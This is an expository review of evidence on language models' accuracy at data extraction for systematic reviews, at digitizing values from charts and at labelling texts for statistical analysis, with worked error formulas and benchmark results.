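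The extraction method can affect accuracy as much as the model does. Kataoka and colleagues compared having GPT-4o extract all the fields at once with having it extract them four at a time and then search again for each one it hadn't found. The second method raised accuracy from 84.4% to 96.3% on ten trials of psoriasis drugs, but lowered it from 72.3% to 54.9% on the insomnia trials.

The results differed because the psoriasis data had few empty fields. In the insomnia data, judging by the scores, about a quarter of the fields should have stayed empty, and GPT-4o had filled 97% of those after being asked to look again. Like an error message about a short list, a second request apparently leads the model to respond as if something must be there. A team that tested this method only on the psoriasis trials would have concluded that it was nearly as good as a careful person.

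Other changes to the prompt had mixed effects. When Oami and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 Pro to check its answer for problems and improve it, the share of outcome entries without errors rose from 28% to 63%. The same instruction made little difference to background data from any of the three models.

The same prompt can produce different data each time it is run, so an accuracy figure from one run may not hold for another. Oami and colleagues ran their extraction three times, at intervals of two to six weeks. For outcomes, only 45% to 66% of the entries were consistent between sessions, depending on the model. They used the public web versions and didn't control the settings, so updates to the models may have contributed to the differences.

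### Mistakes in the reference standard

All these scores depend on which answers count as correct, and people make mistakes too. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, people working alone extracted 89.0% of the elements correctly. If their uncorrected answers had been the reference standard, a perfect extraction would have scored only about 89%. The study used a better reference standard, which its preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls "enhanced human data extraction".

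In many studies, researchers correct the human answers during the study. When Oami and colleagues noticed a discrepancy or an omission in the human data, they went back to the articles and updated the reference data. In the health-economics review, a senior reviewer settled disagreements between the tool's output and the person who checked it. These corrections help, but they depend on someone noticing a problem.

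Reference data can also contain answers that aren't in the paper. The original reviewers got some values in the insomnia data by contacting the trials' authors, and Kataoka and colleagues acknowledge that this could have lowered their system's scores.

Sometimes a model and human reviewers disagree and neither is wrong. Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination vs interpretation*, compared GPT-4o's answers with those in a published review of AI in medical education. The review had 17 questions for each of 187 papers, or 3,179 answers in total. Some questions were simple, such as the title or country, while others required judgement, such as the rationale for using AI.

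The human and AI answers disagreed in 769 cases, or 24.2%. In 330 of these, both answers were complete and justifiable. In another 253, an answer lacked detail or was off by one category. The AI gave 48 inaccurate answers (1.5% of the total), compared with 139 human ones (4.4%). The human errors included naming the wrong medical specialty and naming a language model when the study hadn't used one.

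Long and colleagues then did their own extraction of five of the items from 30 of the papers. Their answers agreed with the original reviewers' no more often than the AI's did, and people disagreed with each other most on the questions where people and the AI had also disagreed. This suggests that much of the AI's apparent inaccuracy comes from the questions.

The result may make the AI look somewhat better than it is. Long and colleagues refined their prompts until agreement with the human answers stopped improving, and another language model, GPT-5-mini, checked the disputed answers against the papers. The questions were also mostly descriptive. Reviewers can reasonably describe a study's rationale in different ways, which is less true of the number of deaths in the treatment group at 90 days.

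People disagree less when the fields are defined more precisely. In the review of COVID-19 simulations, two trained reviewers read each paper and agreed on 74% of the answers on average, before a third person resolved the conflicts. The two researchers who prepared the reference for Xie and colleagues agreed on 97% of the study–target pairs. Each target already specified the population, the time point and the type of analysis, which left little room for choice. Reviewers who define their fields that closely will also be able to tell an error from a reasonable difference in interpretation.

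### Errors that both methods share

Some studies check only the answers on which the AI and the reviewers disagree. Long and colleagues did this, so their figures of 1.5% and 4.4% leave out every mistake on which the two agreed. The protocol *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, for a planned test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, also limits checking to disagreements.

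As with two human readers, the comparison can't reveal a value that both methods miss, such as a result that appears only in a supplement. Omissions were the most common error with both methods in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, so a comparison that skips agreements may undercount them.

The protocol also leaves out some errors that follow from others. Of the 70 elements per trial, 26 depend on another element. For example, the estimate for the primary outcome can be right only if the extractor has picked the right outcome. If the outcome is wrong, the estimate won't count as another error. This avoids counting one mistake twice, but the final error rate won't measure how many wrong values would reach the analysis.

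Newer models may also have been trained on the published review used to test them. Long and colleagues excluded GPT-5 from most of their analysis because it had apparently been trained on the review, including its extracted data. On several questions, GPT-5 agreed with the human answers more often than the other models did. A model that has memorized the answers will also reproduce the reviewers' mistakes, which will be scored as correct. Kataoka and colleagues avoided this risk for GPT-4o by developing their system on a review published after the model's training data ended.

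### The case for adoption and the case for caution

Supporters of using language models can point out that the models should be compared with current practice, in which a person extracting data by hand gets about one element in nine wrong or leaves it out. Mathes and colleagues had already found high human error rates in older studies. Claude and a verifier made slightly fewer errors than people alone, even with early models, and took less time.

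The change in procedure is also small for teams that already use one extractor and one verifier, because the model replaces only the extractor. The team can use the 41 minutes saved to check the outcomes a second time. In Long and colleagues' results, the reviewers had more often stated something the source paper didn't support, whereas several of the AI's errors were omissions. This suggests that comparing the two extractions would also expose mistakes that only one of them makes.

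Language models can save a great deal of work in large reviews. The reviewers of the COVID-19 simulations needed about a year to extract data from 536 papers. Cinar and colleagues processed the same papers for less than $10 per model. At that price, a team could update a review whenever new studies appear, or extract data from papers that nobody would otherwise have read. In such cases, a team that rejects imperfect extraction may be left with an outdated review or none at all.

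The models are also improving. On the same five insomnia trials, o3 scored 14 percentage points higher than GPT-4o. Both are now old, and most published accuracy figures are for models that reviewers would no longer choose.

The favourable result from the six reviews came from a model and a person working together. In the tests on insomnia and pancreatic cancer, models working alone got about a quarter of the fields wrong or left them incomplete. The result from the six reviews is therefore not evidence that reviewers can drop the human check.

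The human check may also be weaker in routine use than in a study. It is hard to stay alert through 60 trials when nearly every entry is right, and a precision of 99% gives the verifier little reason to suspect that the blank entries are wrong. Some of the time saved could come from less careful reading. The figures for the six reviews show no sign of this, since the verified extractions were at least as accurate as the human ones. But the people who checked those extractions were working with early models and had good reason to expect mistakes.

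Averages can hide the most damaging errors. A meta-analysis combines outcomes, but an extraction with bad outcome data can still score well overall if it gets the country, design and participants' ages right. In one study on pancreatic cancer, more than half of the cost entries were incorrect, although the overall mean score was 73%.

A model's errors may also be more uniform than a person's. A badly chosen prompt can cause the same mistake in the data from every trial in a review, whereas a person who misunderstands a table usually does so for only one trial. When GPT-4o went over the insomnia data a second time, for example, it filled in nearly all the fields that should have been empty. Mistakes in the same direction don't cancel out when someone pools the results.

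Newer models only partly reduce the need for caution. In most of the systems that Xie and colleagues tested, GPT-6.1 Terra produced far fewer wrong results than DeepSeek but left out more of the results that the trials reported. Even in the best system, 61 of the 195 reported results were missing or wrong. A better score on one task therefore doesn't guarantee a more complete table. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues point out that changing models mid-project may require a new evaluation.

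On balance, the evidence supports using a model as the first of two readers, with a person who checks its outcome data against the report and looks for results it left blank. The evidence doesn't support letting a model extract numbers for a meta-analysis without that check. A team can reduce the remaining uncertainty by extracting data by hand from a sample of its own trials, preferably including some that don't report every outcome, and scoring the values the model enters separately from the fields it leaves blank.

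The Sonnet 4.6 protocol includes a small test, on 25 trials, of whether a second model could replace the human verifier. It uses extractions in which the researchers have already identified errors. If Claude misses an error, they will tell it which element to correct and see whether it can. This second step is easier than real verification, because in a real review nobody knows in advance which elements are wrong.

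## Reading numbers off charts

Some reports give a result only as a chart. To use it, someone has to estimate the number from the position of a bar or marker, which researchers call digitization. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can now write out the numbers directly, but their output doesn't show which values they misread.

### From position to value

A person digitizing a chart first calibrates each axis by marking two points on it, usually ticks, and entering their printed values. They then locate the data marker or the top of the bar and convert its position into a value.

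On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal differences. If the ticks for *v*₁ and *v*₂ are at pixel positions *p*₁ and *p*₂, a marker at position *p* has the value

*v* = *v*₁ + *t*(*v*₂ − *v*₁), where *t* = (*p* − *p*₁)/(*p*₂ − *p*₁).

Suppose the report on the knee trial had shown the pain scores only as a chart, with the tick for 0 at pixel row 500 and the tick for 50 at row 100, counting from the top of the image. If the exercise marker is at row 226, *t* is 274/400, or 0.685, and the value is 34.25, close to the true mean of 34.2. Placing the marker four pixels too high adds half a point anywhere on the axis.

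On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. The formula becomes

*v* = *v*₁ × (*v*₂/*v*₁)^*t*.

If the axis were logarithmic and the two ticks read 10 and 1,000, the same marker would stand for 10 × 100^0.685, or about 234. Placing it four pixels too high would give 245. A position error of Δ*p* multiplies the value by (*v*₂/*v*₁)^(Δ*p*/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)), so these four pixels add 4.7% to any value on the axis, which is about 0.5 at 10 and 47 at 1,000. Treating the axis as linear causes a larger error. A marker halfway between 100 and 1,000 stands for 316, but the linear formula gives 550.

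*LinePilot Digitizer* (2026) points out that calibration errors affect every value read from the chart. If someone types 40 for the tick at 50, every value comes out 20% too low. The benefit of exercise drops from 7.4 points to 5.9, and nothing in the table looks odd.

Using more than two ticks makes such mistakes easier to find, because a misread label won't fit the same line as the others. In the pipeline described in *Structured Extraction of Diffraction Data from Covalent Organic Frameworks* (2026), image-processing software finds the tick marks and a language model reads the numbers beside them. The software then fits a line and checks that the axis is plausible. In 165 of 5,295 attempts on figures, it accepted a fit only after the model had reread the ticks from an enlarged image. Even a good fit can be inaccurate, because printed labels may be rounded. *Automated High-Precision Extraction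 and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) identifies this rounding as the main source of calibration error in figures that store exact coordinates.

### Digitizing by hand and by model

With manual tools, a person clicks on points in a chart and the software calculates their values. In *EasyNData* (2007), the user first clicks on two points, types in their values and selects an option if an axis is logarithmic. The instructions recommend checking a few easy points afterwards. The widely used WebPlotDigitizer also maps pixels to values using points the user supplies, according to its manual, Automeris' *Digitize Charts*.

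People can be very accurate with these tools. *Contextualizing the biological relevance of standardized high‐resolution respirometry to assess mitochondrial function*, a study of human muscle, compared 80 values digitized from the researchers' own publications with the original measurements and found a deviation of 0.85%. *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted* reached the conclusion in its title using time-series graphs that four people digitized after about an hour of training.

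Figures from clinical trials may be harder to read. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) cites a study in which two people using a digitizing tool agreed with the trial authors' data 75% and 73% of the time. When they estimated the values without the tool, they agreed 66% and 69% of the time.

A vision-language model converts an image of a chart into a table, usually without recording where it placed the ticks and markers, so nobody can retrace how it arrived at a value. In *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, He, Peng and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had often extracted data from charts. Those who used language models said they could easily see whether data were missing, but not whether the values were right. With text, omissions tend to be harder to spot than wrong values, because a reader can look up an extracted number but may not notice one that the model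 left out.

### Misreading a single value

*PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,119 questions about figures from 1,066 biology preprints. Each question asks for one value, such as the height of a particular bar, and the reference answer comes from the preprint's released data. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was within 5% of the reference for 87.5% of the questions and within 2% for 73.8%. All 16 models gave a number every time, so no refusal or blank warned of a wrong answer.

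The test also gives a rough idea of how well people do. Reviewers used WebPlotDigitizer to check 1,205 candidate questions and got within 2% of the proposed answer for at least 89% of them. They may have already known the proposed answers, so this probably overstates their accuracy. It still suggests that a careful person with a digitizing tool is more precise than the best of these models. The benchmark also favours large, uncrowded marks, so models may do worse on a typical figure.

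Logarithmic axes caused many of the errors that Zhang, Li and colleagues inspected. The models usually recognised the scale but misjudged values between the ticks. One model answered 300 when the true value was 252.59, which is 19% too high. On an axis with ticks at 100 and 1,000, the distance between those two values is only about 7% of the distance between the ticks.

Models also tend to report the nearest labelled tick. In one bar chart with ticks from 0 to 4, a bar representing 4.99 extends past the last tick. Eight of the 16 models answered 4, and three answered 5.

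### Dense charts and long answers

To digitize a scatter plot, a model may have to write coordinates for hundreds of markers. *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (Goel, Das and Takahashi, 2026) tested whether the last coordinates are as accurate as the first. The study used four general-purpose models and a version of one of them, Gemma 4 31B, further trained on 22,285 annotated biomedical charts. The test charts were 175 panels from biomedical articles (115 scatter plots and 60 line charts) and 300 synthetic charts in which the position of every point was known.

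For scoring, they took logarithms of the values on any logarithmic axis, then rescaled both axes so that the true data ran from 0 to 1. A model's point counts as correct if it is within 0.02 of any true point. If the true values run from 0 to 50, a point in the right horizontal position can be off by one unit and still count. For recall, a true point counts as found if any of the model's points is that close to it. The score ignores which series a point belongs to, so a treatment value recorded for the control group still counts as correct.

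GPT-5.6 Luna's precision on real scatter plots fell from 61.4% in the first quarter of its output to 49.1% in the last. For Qwen3.8 Flash, it fell from 50.3% to 27.9%. The table shows the drop in percentage points for all five models and the results of three further tests.

| Model | Fall, real charts | Fall beyond the effect of incomplete annotation | Fall, synthetic charts | Loss when the same points come late |
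|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.2 | 12.3 | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 22.4 | 14.2 | 8.6 | 23.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, further trained | 13.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 23.9 |

Annotators had marked only some of the points in dense clouds, so a correctly extracted point could count as wrong because nobody had marked it. If they marked fewer points on the right, where the models finish, even a perfect extraction would seem to get worse. To estimate this effect, Goel and colleagues split the annotated points at random into two halves and scored one against the other, as if it were a model's extraction. Its precision fell by about 4 percentage points from left to right. All five models lost more than that, by 5.0 to 14.2 points. Their precision also fell on the synthetic charts, where the annotation is complete.

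Another possibility is that the right side of a chart is harder to read. To test this, the researchers asked for the points in reverse order. Only GPT-5.6 Luna, of the models they tried, reliably did so. When it started from the right, its precision there rose from 48.5% to 51.7%, while its precision on the left fell from 60.9% to 58.2%. Precision was higher on the left in both orders, so the order of writing explains only part of the gap.

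To test all five models, the researchers changed the charts instead of the prompt. They mirrored the data in synthetic scatter plots, so that points on the right moved to the left and came early in the output. On charts with a single series, every model's precision on the same points was lower when it wrote them late, by 5.8 to 23.9 percentage points. Mirroring also moves the points to the other side of the image, so it doesn't completely isolate the effect of order, but both tests support the same conclusion.

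The decline matters mainly for dense scatter plots. Goel and colleagues found no significant decline on real line charts, which needed much shorter outputs. They also found that values later in a table tended to be less accurate, but asking for a whole table was no worse than asking for one value at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error was 7.2% with whole tables and 7.4% with single values. A reviewer extracting six numbers from a bar chart has more reason to worry about how precisely the model reads the axis than about the length of its answer.

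### Invented grids and copied series

Partway through a list of points, a model sometimes stops following the chart and repeats an earlier block, copies one series into another, or fills part of the plot with an evenly spaced grid. Goel and colleagues call this collapse. Their detection program flagged it in 10.4% of GPT-5.6 Luna's outputs for real scatter plots, 42.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 71.4% of Qwen3.8 Flash's. Gemma still collapsed on 62.6% of the real scatter plots after further training on charts, and in half of those cases the pattern began within the first 8% of the points.

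A flag doesn't prove the points are wrong, because approximate readings can look regular by chance. The program flagged one output in which all 109 points were correct. But it flagged none of the 300 sets of true points from the synthetic charts, so false alarms are probably uncommon.

Software accepts collapsed output because it fits the schema, which requires a list of number pairs. An invented grid meets that requirement, and its values are plausible. A search for repeated rows may find a copied series, but it won't find a grid, because every point in a grid is different. The software also can't compare the length of the list with the number of markers on the chart, because nobody has counted the markers. Someone would have to plot the points over the original chart to see that they don't match.

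The prompt can make models invent more points. The researchers left a rectangle empty in 60 synthetic scatter plots and counted the points each model placed there. GPT-5.6 Luna placed 9, but it placed 651 when the prompt stated how many points the chart contained and required at least that many. Barali and Paudel saw the same kind of padding when a schema set a minimum length for a list, but most of the added text in that case came from the document.

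The researchers divided each plot into 12 tiles and ran the further-trained Gemma on one tile at a time, with the rest of the plot painted white. Recall rose from 48% to 67%, but overall precision didn't change significantly (46.5% for whole charts and 44.5% for tiles), so more than half of the points the model extracted were still wrong.

Precision also fell as the model listed more points within a tile. In calls that produced more than 100 points, it was 42.5% for the first 50 and 24.0% for points 100 to 199. The model wrote points for 49 of 78 blank tiles, although some of those points may belong to markers just outside the tile's edge. Tiling therefore suits tasks where missing points do more harm than false ones and a person will check the result.

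The cause is still unclear. As the output grew, the further-trained Gemma gave less weight to the image and more to what it had already written. But these weights didn't predict which individual points were wrong. Length alone doesn't seem to be the cause either. When the answer began with correct points supplied by the researchers, the next 50 points were about as accurate after 200 of them as after 20. The model may be building on its own earlier mistakes.

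### Why some tests give much higher scores

Carstensen developed PlotPick, a tool that finds figures in PDFs and sends them to a vision-language model. The accompanying paper tests nine models, though not the tool itself, on 300 synthetic charts from the ChartX collection. Scores ranged from 79.1% for Mistral Large 3 to 96.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7%, but in Goel and colleagues' study, only 29.9% of its points on real scatter plots were correct.

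Much of the difference comes from the tolerance. Carstensen counted a number as correct if it was within 5% of the true value. When Goel and colleagues widened their tolerance from 0.02 to 0.05, Claude Haiku 4.5's precision on real scatter plots rose to 65.3%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 55.2% to 88.8%. (The two tolerances aren't identical, because one depends on the value and the other on the range of the data.)

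A 5% error may be harmless in a single value but large in a comparison. Carstensen gives the example of two groups with means of 20 and 22 and a standard deviation of 5. Their standardised mean difference (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) is 0.40. If a model misreads the means by 5% in opposite directions, the result becomes either −0.02 or 0.82, even though the readings of both means still count as correct.

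The ChartX charts are also simpler than dense scatter plots. Two of the six chart types have the values printed next to the marks, so a model can copy them without reading the axis. He et al. measured how much this helps by producing 50 charts with and without printed values. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of 1.3% with them and 7.2% without.

The number of data points also affects accuracy, though more for some models than others. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (Berkane, Wang and Majumder, 2026) introduces WB-ChartExtract, a benchmark made from World Bank data. Its charts have no printed values and average seven times as many data points as those in ChartQA, an older benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88 on ChartQA and 61 on WB-ChartExtract, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88 on both.

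Finally, the ChartX score compares the numbers in the model's table with those in the reference table without checking which row or column they are in, so a table that swapped the exercise and usual-care means would get full marks. The score even gives credit for digits in labels, such as a year or the 1 in "Q1". Goel and colleagues also ignored which series a point belonged to, but their test required the horizontal and vertical positions to match.

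The first version of the PlotPick paper contained a silent error. In a test on another benchmark, PlotQA, the scoring program used the wrong field for horizontal bar charts, so for 427 of the 529 charts it compared the model's answer with the category labels, which were years, instead of the lengths of the bars. The models appeared to score 86% to 99%, mostly because their tables contained a column of years. With the scoring corrected, the six models scored 57% to 89%. Four scored below DePlot, an older model built specifically for charts, although the first version had reported that all six beat it.

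### Taking several readings

A model can give different answers when it rereads a chart, so Berkane and colleagues ask for the table up to 20 times, match up the rows and columns, and take the median of each cell. If five readings of the usual-care mean are 41, 42, 42, 44 and 52, the median is 42, and it would still be 42 if the highest reading were 45.

The spread of the readings can serve as a warning. For each cell, the method takes the median distance of the readings from their median and divides it by that median. In this example the distances are 1, 0, 0, 2 and 10, so the median distance is 1 and the spread is 1/42, or 2.4%.

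On WB-ChartExtract, taking the median of repeated readings raised the score of Seed 1.6 Flash from 35 to 43 and that of Qwen3-VL from 53 to 56. TinyChart, a specialised chart model, gained less than one point. Choosing a better model would have helped more, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88 with a single reading. The spread between readings was a weak guide to accuracy. Its correlation with a chart's score was between −0.30 and −0.37, depending on how the researchers averaged the cells, so readings with little spread could still contain many errors.

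Repeated readings can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If it reads the 4.99 bar as 4 in all 20 readings, the median is 4 and the spread is zero. The readings will also agree if the model consistently misreads an axis, assigns two lines to the wrong groups or takes a standard error for a standard deviation. A series it never notices won't appear in any of the tables. Using several models may not help either, since eight of the 16 models in PlotGround read that bar as 4.

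Filtering points by repeated readings also removes correct ones on dense scatter plots. Goel and colleagues kept only the points from GPT-5.6 Luna that a second reading confirmed, which raised precision by 5.8 percentage points but lowered recall by 14.1. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 31B checked their own points on synthetic charts, they were almost as likely to discard a correct point as a wrong one.

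### Training models and correcting their output

People usually look at a chart's axes before they judge its values. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-VL, a small open-weight model, in a similar order. It first learned to give the coordinates of a single mark in an otherwise empty chart, from 40,000 images for each of two coordinate systems. It then learned to turn whole charts into tables, from another 50,000 examples. Its average error, measured as a share of the largest value in the chart, fell from 16.01% to 4.87%, the lowest of any model tested, including much larger ones from 2025.

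Most of the improvement came from training on whole charts. A model that skipped the first stage, learning to read the axes, had an error of 5.94%, so that stage lowered the average error by only about one percentage point. It cut the error on bar charts from 10.82% to 5.66%, but made line and pie charts slightly worse. He and colleagues don't consider even the fully trained model reliable enough to work without a person.

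They therefore built a tool that lets the user see again where each value falls on the chart. The user calibrates the axes, and the software draws the model's values as markers that the user can drag into place. Twelve participants each checked 24 real charts. They took an average of 31 seconds for a chart with six points and only 33 seconds for one with fifteen, because calibration took up most of the time.

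These times are encouraging, but the study doesn't show how many errors users would catch on their own, because participants could move on only after an experimenter had confirmed their values were accurate. The charts also had few points. Plotting the values over the original chart would immediately expose an invented grid, but it might not expose a swapped label, since each marker would still sit on a real data point.

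When researchers have released the data behind a chart, nobody needs to read numbers off it. Zhang, Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5, working as an agent that can run code, 500 questions about results shown in figures. With the article's text and figures, it got 90.0% of the answers within 5% of the correct value, often by enlarging the chart and measuring pixel positions. With the text and the data files, it got 97.4% right at about a quarter of the cost.

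While building the benchmark, however, the researchers found eight figures that seemed to contradict their data files. In one, the file gave a value of 8.28 for a bar that ended at about 7.7. GPT-5.6 Sol's readings matched the figure in all eight cases, so a reviewer who scored the readings against the data files would have marked correct ones as wrong.

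## Labelling texts for statistical analysis

When a model labels a speech as opposing a tax, it extracts a category instead of a number. Checking the label means reading the speech and judging it again, whereas someone who doubts a number read off a bar chart can measure the bar again.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, mention two typical studies that analyse such labels. In one, researchers labelled online posts by whether they accuse local Chinese officials of corruption, to measure how much censors suppress such posts. In the other, researchers labelled the tone of political advertisements to see how politicians change their tone between online and offline campaigns.

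In the simplest regression, the outcome is the label (1 or 0) and the explanatory variable is a group, such as the speaker's party. The slope is then the difference between the two groups' shares of 1s, so wrong labels change the slope by as much as they change that difference.

### How wrong labels change a difference

Two rates describe a model's labelling errors. Sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of texts in the category that get the label, and specificity (*Sp*) is the share of the other texts that correctly don't get it. If a share *p* of the texts truly belongs to the category, the share *q* that gets the label is

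*q* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) = (1 − *Sp*) + *p* × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

If both groups have the same error rates, the term 1 − *Sp* cancels when one subtracts one group's share from the other's:

*q*₁ − *q*₂ = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂).

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the factor is 0.85, so a true difference of 10 percentage points shows up as 8.5. The effect looks weaker than it is but has the same direction, and if there is no true difference, the labels don't create one.

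Unequal error rates can create a false difference between groups. Suppose that 20% of the speeches in each of two parties truly oppose a tax, and that the model's sensitivity is 90% for both. Its specificity is 95% for the first party but 90% for the second, perhaps because speakers in the second party often quote opponents of the tax before answering them. On average, the model would label 22% of the first party's speeches as opposing the tax and 26% of the second's.

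| | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed and labelled as opposed | 18% | 18% |
| Not opposed but labelled as opposed | 4% | 8% |
| All speeches labelled as opposed | 22% | 26% |
| Accuracy of the labels | 94% | 90% |

With 5,000 speeches per party, the standard error of the difference is 0.85 points. The four-point gap is 4.7 times as large, and chance alone would produce such a gap about three times in a million. With only 500 speeches per party, the same gap wouldn't be significant. Collecting more speeches therefore makes the researcher more confident in a difference that doesn't exist.

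The same error rates can also hide a real difference. If 24.7% of the first party's speeches opposed the tax, the model would label 26% of each party's speeches as opposing it.

Accuracy doesn't warn of this problem, and neither does the average error. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a case in which a model scores one group slightly too high and the other slightly too low. With *Z* for the group and *ε* for the error, a regression on the model's scores gives

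slope = true slope + Cov(*Z*, *ε*)/Var(*Z*).

If the groups are the same size and the errors are +2 points in one and −2 in the other, the overall average is correct, but the slope is off by four points.

Sometimes the label is the explanatory variable, as in the study of censorship. Suppose the deletion rate is 10 percentage points higher for posts that accuse officials than for other posts, 20% of posts make such an accusation, and the model again has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. About 82% of the posts it labels as accusations are accusations, as are about 3% of the rest. If the model's errors are unrelated to deletion, the estimated difference is 7.9 points instead of 10. Statisticians call this attenuation. Errors that depend on deletion can make the estimate too high or too low.

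The errors therefore matter if they are related to anything else in the analysis. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as implicitly choosing an error profile, and gives the example of a model used to find harmful side effects in patients' records. If the model misses more of them in the treatment group than in the comparison group, the drug will look safer than it is. Another model with the same overall accuracy might miss more in the comparison group, which would make the drug look less safe than it is.

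### Testing 2,361 hypotheses with model labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors change a conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets that already had reference labels, mostly assigned by people. The texts included tweets, news articles, party manifestos and survey responses. Eighteen models, from Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters to GPT-4o, labelled the texts using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

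The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a category is more common in one of two groups within a dataset, such as whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. About half of the splits used information that came with the data, such as the party or the author's sex. Most of the others depended on whether the text contains a certain word. For each hypothesis, the researchers ran a logistic regression with the reference labels and then repeated it with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, for a total of 1.4 million regressions.

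A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the reference labels showed none, missed one that the reference labels showed, or reversed its direction. The results for some of the models, in percent, were:

| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 32 | 4 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26 | 32 | 5 | 32 |
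| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29 | 37 | 7 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26 | 59 | 16 | 50 |
| Random choice | 8 | 93 | 4 | 53 |

The paper's abstract reports that the strongest models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses. This figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the reference labels. With GPT-4o, conclusions were wrong for about 26% of hypotheses without a difference and 36% of those with one, which average to 31%.

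The smallest model's labels were little better than random. Larger models did better, but going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added only five points. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference between the groups was off by 40% on average. Only 2.7% of these estimates came within 10% of the reference.

The risk depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o's was 2% for detecting humour and 49% for judging the political leaning of news articles. More accurate labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but in one task with children's essays, some labels with an F1 of 93% still gave the wrong conclusion half the time. For several models and tasks, the labels did worse than reference labels with enough random errors added to give the same F1. One would expect this if the models' error rates differed between the groups.

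Conclusions about small effects were the least reliable. When the reference labels gave a *p* value just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a significant difference in up to about 70% of cases. The risk of a wrong conclusion fell as effects grew larger, but it didn't disappear.

Baumann and colleagues also tried to predict which conclusions would be wrong. Their predictors together explained only 15% of the variation. Within that 15%, the most important predictor was whether the original analysis had found a significant difference (57%), followed by the task (21%), the distance from the significance threshold (10%) and the F1 of the labels (8%). The choice of model contributed 2.5%. The prompt's level of detail and whether it contained examples contributed about 0.1%.

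The prompt still matters despite that last figure. A better prompt works mainly by making the labels more accurate, and the analysis already counts accuracy separately. The best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average. But researchers at Caltech found that models label better when their concept of a category matches the dataset's definition, and that a better prompt often fails to correct a wrong concept.

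### Accidental errors and deliberate choice

The 31% is the risk for someone who picks a reasonable prompt, runs a strong model once and reports the result. Baumann and colleagues also asked what someone could achieve by trying every combination of model and prompt and reporting only the most convenient result. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the reference labels, at least one combination produced a significant difference. Where the reference labels did differ, at least one combination hid the difference in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%.

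With only the seven strongest models, which a reviewer would probably accept without question, these figures fell to 70%, 68% and 20%. Requiring a second prompt to confirm the result doesn't help much. For 59% of the hypotheses where there was no difference, one of the seven models produced a false difference with at least two prompts.

The high rates partly reflect the number of attempts. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 combinations. Even with perfect labels, 90 independent tests at the 5% level would yield at least one false positive 99% of the time, though the real tests aren't independent because they use the same texts. The rates therefore reflect the researcher's freedom to choose a model and prompt much more than the quality of any one model.

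In practice, accident and manipulation are hard to separate. A researcher may revise a prompt several times and stop when the results look sensible, without meaning to deceive anyone. The published paper will describe one model and one prompt either way, so a reader can't tell how many others the researcher tried. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model, prompt and settings in advance and reporting every combination tested. They also suggest publishing the results from all reasonable combinations. In the blog post *Language Model Hacking*, Card doubts that anyone can list all the reasonable combinations and points out that running them could be very expensive.

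### What counts as a wrong conclusion

The strict measure behind the 31% inflates the figure. If the reference labels give a *p* value of 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, the measure counts this as a missed difference, even though the two regressions practically agree. Card attributes much of the fragility near the threshold to using a threshold at all, which would cause problems with any kind of label.

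Baumann and colleagues tested whether the coefficient from the model's labels differed significantly from the one from the reference labels. For GPT-4o, it did in 61% of the comparisons that led to a wrong conclusion, 28% of those that led to a right one and 37% of all comparisons. These percentages imply that about 26% of all comparisons led to a wrong conclusion, if each counts equally. This includes about 16% in which the coefficients differed significantly and another 10% in which the result crossed the threshold without a significant difference between the coefficients.

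But the measure also misses errors. In about 21% of comparisons, GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion but a clearly different coefficient, which is still an error for a researcher who wants to know how large an effect is.

A second problem is that the measure assumes the reference labels are correct, although many of the tasks had only one annotator per text. Card suspects that a strong model is sometimes more reliable than the crowdworkers or students who made the original labels. *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024) reports such a case for political messages on social media. Mistakes in the reference labels would make the models look worse than they are.

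Baumann and colleagues generally dropped a text if several people had labelled it and their labels differed. This also made the test easier for the models, because it removed many of the hardest texts. It weakens one of the paper's more surprising findings, that a model's risk is unrelated to how well people agree on the task. After the filtering, agreement was perfect in all but five of the tasks for which the researchers could calculate it, so there was little variation to study.

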